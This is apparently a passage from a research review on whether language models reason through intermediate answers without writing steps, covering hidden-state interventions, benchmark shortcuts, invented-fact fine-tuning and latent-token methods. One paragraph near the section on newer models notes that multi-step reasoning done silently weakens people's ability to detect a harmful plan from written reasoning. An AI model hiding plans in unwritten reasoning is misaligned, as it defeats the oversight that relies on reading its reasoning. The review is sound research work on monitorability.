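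Shi also ran the test in reverse on models trained with LEGIBLE, a new method that makes the hidden state for the phrase resemble the one for the new country. Putting the old country back cut two-hop accuracy from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31. This is good evidence that these models depended on the intermediate answer, but LEGIBLE was designed to make that hidden state usable, so the repairs to models trained without it are better evidence about ordinary models.

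Shi also measured how late in the network the models still depend on the phrase. In Llama-3-8B, blocking all attention to the phrase from layer 18 of 32 onward preserved 95 percent of correct answers, which fits the zeroing experiment. Across the three models, blocking attention to it from the early layers removed only 40 to 48 percent of correct answers. The models must have produced the others some other way, perhaps through a shortcut or from information at other positions.

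Shi found that in Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens almost never ranked the intermediate answer among the top ten tokens at the end of the phrase, on facts the model knew. This is a problem for any method that relies on the lens. Shi then trained models to move that hidden state towards the vector that makes a model output the country's name, and two-hop accuracy was only 0.22 to 0.23. Training it towards the state the model has when reading the name gave 0.62 to 0.71. A1 consists of logits, so it measures how close the model is to outputting each country. If the same difference exists at the last position, where Shalev and colleagues took their readings, A1 may be only an indirect sign of what the second hop uses.

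Small models trained on artificial facts give clearer evidence. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch and replaced the hidden state for an intermediate answer with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the final answer more often stayed the same after the replacement, and the model also became better at new two-hop questions. Replacing the state with noise destroyed the answer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), interventions on models trained for up to four hops showed that earlier intermediate answers affected the result in shallower layers and later ones in deeper layers. These results support the view that models work through a chain of intermediate answers, at least when training produces such a chain. But each step in Zhang and colleagues'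 task had only one correct result, so training put little pressure on the model to represent several candidates.

### One candidate or several

The swaps show that a model can use an intermediate answer, and that in some cases it does. They do not distinguish a chain from distributional reasoning, because both predict that replacing Texas with California will produce Sacramento. In distributional reasoning, the swap gives California by far the highest score, so the second step gives Sacramento the highest score.

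Shi's method replaces the whole hidden state at one position, including any lower-ranked countries encoded there. The second hop still works, often better than before, so lower-ranked candidates are not necessary for a correct answer. Shalev and colleagues instead propose that Belgium's score affects the score of Brussels even when France and Paris rank first. Measuring only whether the top answer is correct cannot test this hypothesis.

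Lindsey and colleagues came closest to testing several candidates, in a medical example. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt contained no diagnosis, but features for pre-eclampsia and for disorders of the bile system were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile disorders.

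The model therefore had a second diagnosis available and a route from it to a symptom. Suppression had a similar effect when the model wrote a poem. Before it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", its features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write towards "habit". But a chain could behave in the same way, because a model that selects the highest-scoring diagnosis will select the next one if researchers remove the first. The diagnosis experiment does not show whether the bile disorders were already raising the score of decreased appetite while pre-eclampsia was still in first place.

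Another medical prompt from Lindsey and colleagues comes closer to the pattern that distributional reasoning predicts. It described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. In the attribution graph, features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) both raised the score of "chest", much as brown and black both raise the score of the letter b. However, the two conditions often occur together, so they are not mutually exclusive as two countries of birth are. The researchers treat such graphs as hypotheses to check by intervention, and they describe no intervention for this one.

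No published study up to December 2026 appears to have directly changed a lower-ranked intermediate answer, left the first-ranked one alone, and measured the effect on the matching final answer. Suppose a model ranks France first and Belgium second. If it uses distributional reasoning, weakening its representation of Belgium should lower the score of Brussels, but if it has already selected France, that score should not fall.

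## Accuracy tests and models trained to reason without words

Researchers can also test latent reasoning without examining a model's internals, by asking it two-hop questions, forbidding written steps and measuring its accuracy. This can show whether the model combines two facts, but only if the model has no easier way to find the final answer. Accuracy does not show how many intermediate answers the model considered.

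### Shortcuts in the celebrity questions

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. The first can arise when the subject and the final answer often appear together in the training data, so the model associates them directly. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "United States" because texts about her often mention that country. The second is guessing from the wording of the question alone. A model may answer "United States" because it is a likely answer to many questions that ask for a country.

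To exclude the first kind, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and kept only questions whose subject and final answer never appeared in the same document. To exclude the second, they used Biran and colleagues' filter, which drops questions that a model can answer from part of the wording. They then measured how often a model combined two facts it knew separately. Models scored about three times as high on a comparison set that had almost the same mix of questions but none of these precautions.

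With the precautions, GPT-4o succeeded on 7.6 percent of questions without written steps and 92.8 percent with them. The first figure is low largely because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the intermediate answer. The 80 percent success rate for countries as intermediate answers comes from at most 166 questions. Only 28 of these are about a person's country of birth, and none asks for a capital.

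The researchers also checked Compositional Celebrities, the dataset that Shalev and colleagues used, against Dolma, an open training corpus. All 468 pairs of celebrity and capital appear together in at least one document. Across the 14 question types in Shalev and colleagues' experiments, about 84 percent of pairs do. One shared document is weak evidence of a link, particularly for latitudes, which are just numbers, and Dolma is only a proxy for the four models' training data. Still, the overlap makes it more plausible that a celebrity's name raises the score of a capital directly.

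These proportions allow a rough check on the regressions. For the five question types about a country's name in another language, an average of 66 percent of pairs share a document, against 94 percent for the other nine types. The same five types had the lowest average R² in Llama-2-13B, which would be expected if remembered links between people and final answers improved the fit. There are exceptions to this pattern: Spanish names had the lowest R² in Mistral even though 97 percent of their pairs share a document, and currency symbols had the highest in Llama-3-8B with only 76 percent. The limit of one token per answer could also explain the pattern.

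A small amount of evidence comes from OLMo 7B, whose complete training data are public. At some point in training, it had learned both facts behind 110 of the filtered questions and answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the separate facts first. No training sequence contained both the subject and the final answer, so even a fairly small model seems to combine facts occasionally.

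### Invented facts

Teaching a model made-up facts is a cleaner way to exclude shortcuts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", an invented city. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts.

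The models learned the facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on the 243 new questions stayed at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the correct city was on average no more probable than a city from a different question. This comparison is more informative than accuracy because even a weak path through Hay should have made Showing slightly more probable.

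Two attempts to help Llama 3 answer two-hop questions failed. In one, the researchers trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the model would reach them in the right order. In the other, they rewarded the model for making the intermediate answer readable through the logit lens. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

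Llama 3 did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. However, such a document puts Russ near Showing, so the model may have learned a direct link. The model also had some success when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. There, it could read the facts instead of recalling them.

The best evidence for latent reasoning comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a natural one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 invented facts about fictional people, such as their countries of birth and favourite programming languages, which were all real. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language was Scala, and a two-hop question could ask who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. The model learned over 99 percent of the invented facts, knew about 65 percent of the natural ones, and answered about 20 percent of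 the two-hop questions. Assuming it never answered correctly without knowing the natural fact, it combined the two facts in about 31 percent of the cases where it knew both. It could not have relied on a remembered link between the person and the answer, because no text connected Hassan-Virtanen with Scala's creator.

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one natural fact made such a difference, but later work by Zhang and colleagues suggests a reason. The small transformer in the later work could use a new fact as the first step of a two-hop question, but could use a fact as the second step only if that fact had already been a second step in two-hop training. Facts about Scala or Finland probably appear as second steps quite often in pre-training text, whereas Hay's birthplace had never been one. If this explanation is right, models should fail when a natural first fact is followed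 by an invented second one, a combination that Balesni and colleagues did not test.

Models can evidently get from a person to a country and then to a fact about that country without a memorized link between the person and the fact, and well-known facts about countries should work well as the second step. But correct answers about real celebrities are weak evidence that models reasoned this way, because the person and the capital have often appeared together in training text. Shalev and colleagues' other experiment avoids that problem by using invented people, but they have no country of birth, so there is no correct answer to check the model's answer against.

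### Newer models

Accuracy without written steps has risen. A typical test question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of one set of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7 percent on the two-hop questions. The higher scores depend partly on filler. The numbers 1 to 300 were added after the question, which gave the model extra positions to compute at but no information. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and 18 percent on three-hop questions.

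Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. The models combined two remembered facts 37 to 64 percent of the time, but at most 12 percent of the time when a question required four. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models answered every two-hop question correctly. The researchers excluded questions whose subject and final answer are directly linked in Wikidata, an online database of facts. This is a weaker filter than searching the training text, because a celebrity and a capital can appear together in thousands of documents without being linked in Wikidata. The models may therefore have answered some of the questions from memory by associating the subject directly with the answer, without combining the facts.

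Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The models trained for the study had up to 8 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training text, and none did reliably better than guessing.

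The largest jump so far comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one series, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after the inventor, and the question gets longer as it identifies Belgrade less directly.

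| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but many of the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Subramani suspects that Astra does better because its looped design passes hidden states through the same layers more than once, giving it more chances to look up a fact. Results from small models make this plausible. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their transformer share parameters with the lower four, and ran the hidden states through them twice, the model could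 also use new facts as second steps.

Balesni and colleagues relate such results to the monitoring of AI systems. If models had to write out even two-step reasoning, they would probably also have to write out a complex harmful plan, and people could read it. The more steps a model can take without writing them out, the less people can rely on its written reasoning to reveal such a plan.

### Several candidates in one hidden state

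A two-hop question can be answered correctly with only one intermediate answer. Some tasks need several, such as counting the points exactly two steps from a starting point in a network. Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of a network's connections, and the models counted these points correctly at most 16 percent of the time. The three main models could name one such point only 9 to 40 percent of the time, though this requires following just one path. They therefore have difficulty with the second step even when they don't need to hold several candidates.

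Studies of models that reason in vectors instead of words address this question more directly. In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach define superposition as a hidden state that encodes, in terms of tokens, "a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". Softmax turns any hidden state into some distribution over tokens, so the important questions are how widely that distribution is spread and whether the model uses the spread.

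The paper studies two methods that replace written steps with latent tokens, which are vectors that the model feeds back to itself as input. Soft Thinking requires no training. At each step, instead of choosing one token, it mixes the input vectors of all tokens in proportion to their probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\, e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the input vector of token $k$, and $p_{t,k}$ is its probability at step $t$. Coconut, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, feeds the model's last hidden state directly back in as the next input. Training gradually replaces written steps with these hidden states.

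With Soft Thinking, off-the-shelf models treated a mixture almost as if it were its most probable token. In QwQ-32B, replacing the mixture with that token barely changed the hidden states (their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). But most of the mixtures were already close to a single token. Their average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.18, about the same as for a mixture of 96 percent one token and 4 percent another. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave a smaller model, Pythia-1B, equal mixtures of random tokens. The spread of its predictions fell sharply in the last layers, and this drop developed gradually over pre-training.

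This kind of late collapse is compatible with distributional reasoning, which concerns logits. Paris can have nearly all the probability while the logit of Brussels still depends on the logit of Belgium.

For Coconut, the researchers used ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug and a zug, that every wug is a blicket, and that Rex is a dax, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that explores both "wug" and "zug" would be using superposition. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models and then removed the latent tokens, which lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99 percent. The final answer already dominated before the first latent token, so the latent tokens were nearly redundant. Any reasoning must have happened across the layers of a single run, which the study did not examine.

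Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version behaved differently. Their latent tokens gave most weight to the correct next category but kept substantial weight on the alternatives. A two-layer model scored 94.5 percent with latent tokens and 13.8 percent without them. ProsQA questions normally offer two options, so a score that far below 50 percent suggests that the removal also disrupted the model in other ways. A repetition with three training runs per design, all with about 15 million parameters, gave these averages:

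| Layers | Numbers per hidden state | With latent tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The narrow, deep models gained almost nothing from latent tokens, possibly because representing several candidates requires a wide hidden state. The models that Shalev and colleagues studied are far wider than any of these, so width is unlikely to limit them.

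*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result for fine-tuned models. Its method, Latent-SFT, which dates from October 2025, trains each latent token to be a mixture of word vectors that summarises a stretch of a written solution and lets the model reconstruct the rest. On four sets of arithmetic problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.8 percent accuracy with Latent-SFT and 53.8 percent with written steps, and the latent chains were 5.5 times shorter. A model of the same size that learned to answer with no intermediate tokens averaged 24.6 percent, so the latent tokens evidently improve accuracy.

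To find out whether they carry several solutions at once, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. They scored each solution by how much probability the latent tokens gave to its text, and converted the scores into shares $P_m$ that add up to one. The effective number of solutions is then

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_m P_m \log P_m\right)$$

This measure is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 4 if four solutions have equal shares. It averaged about 3 to 4, well above the paper's threshold of 1.7 for parallel reasoning.

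A serious weakness of the measure is that it compares the solutions only with one another. If the latent tokens matched none of four solutions, all four would get the same score and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would again be 4. Alternative solutions to one problem also share many digits and symbols, so a model following a single solution would assign some probability to the others. Applying the measure to latent tokens from unrelated problems would show how much of the result is due to this.

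Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' measures are stricter, since they separate the correct next step from specific wrong ones and test whether removing the latent tokens matters. Their results don't necessarily contradict those of Deng and colleagues, because the training methods differ. Coconut lets the model learn how to use latent tokens, whereas Latent-SFT trains the content of each one directly, on different problems and with mostly larger models.

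Neither study directly confirms or refutes distributional reasoning. A latent token carries information from one run of the model to the next, while Shalev and colleagues' hypothesis is about what happens between the layers in a single run, in ordinary models that receive no latent tokens. A model might ignore a mixture in its input and still develop scores for several countries after reading a single name. Experiments with models trained from scratch show that a transformer can keep several candidates in one hidden state and depend on that state later, but those models learned this on a task that rewards searching several paths.
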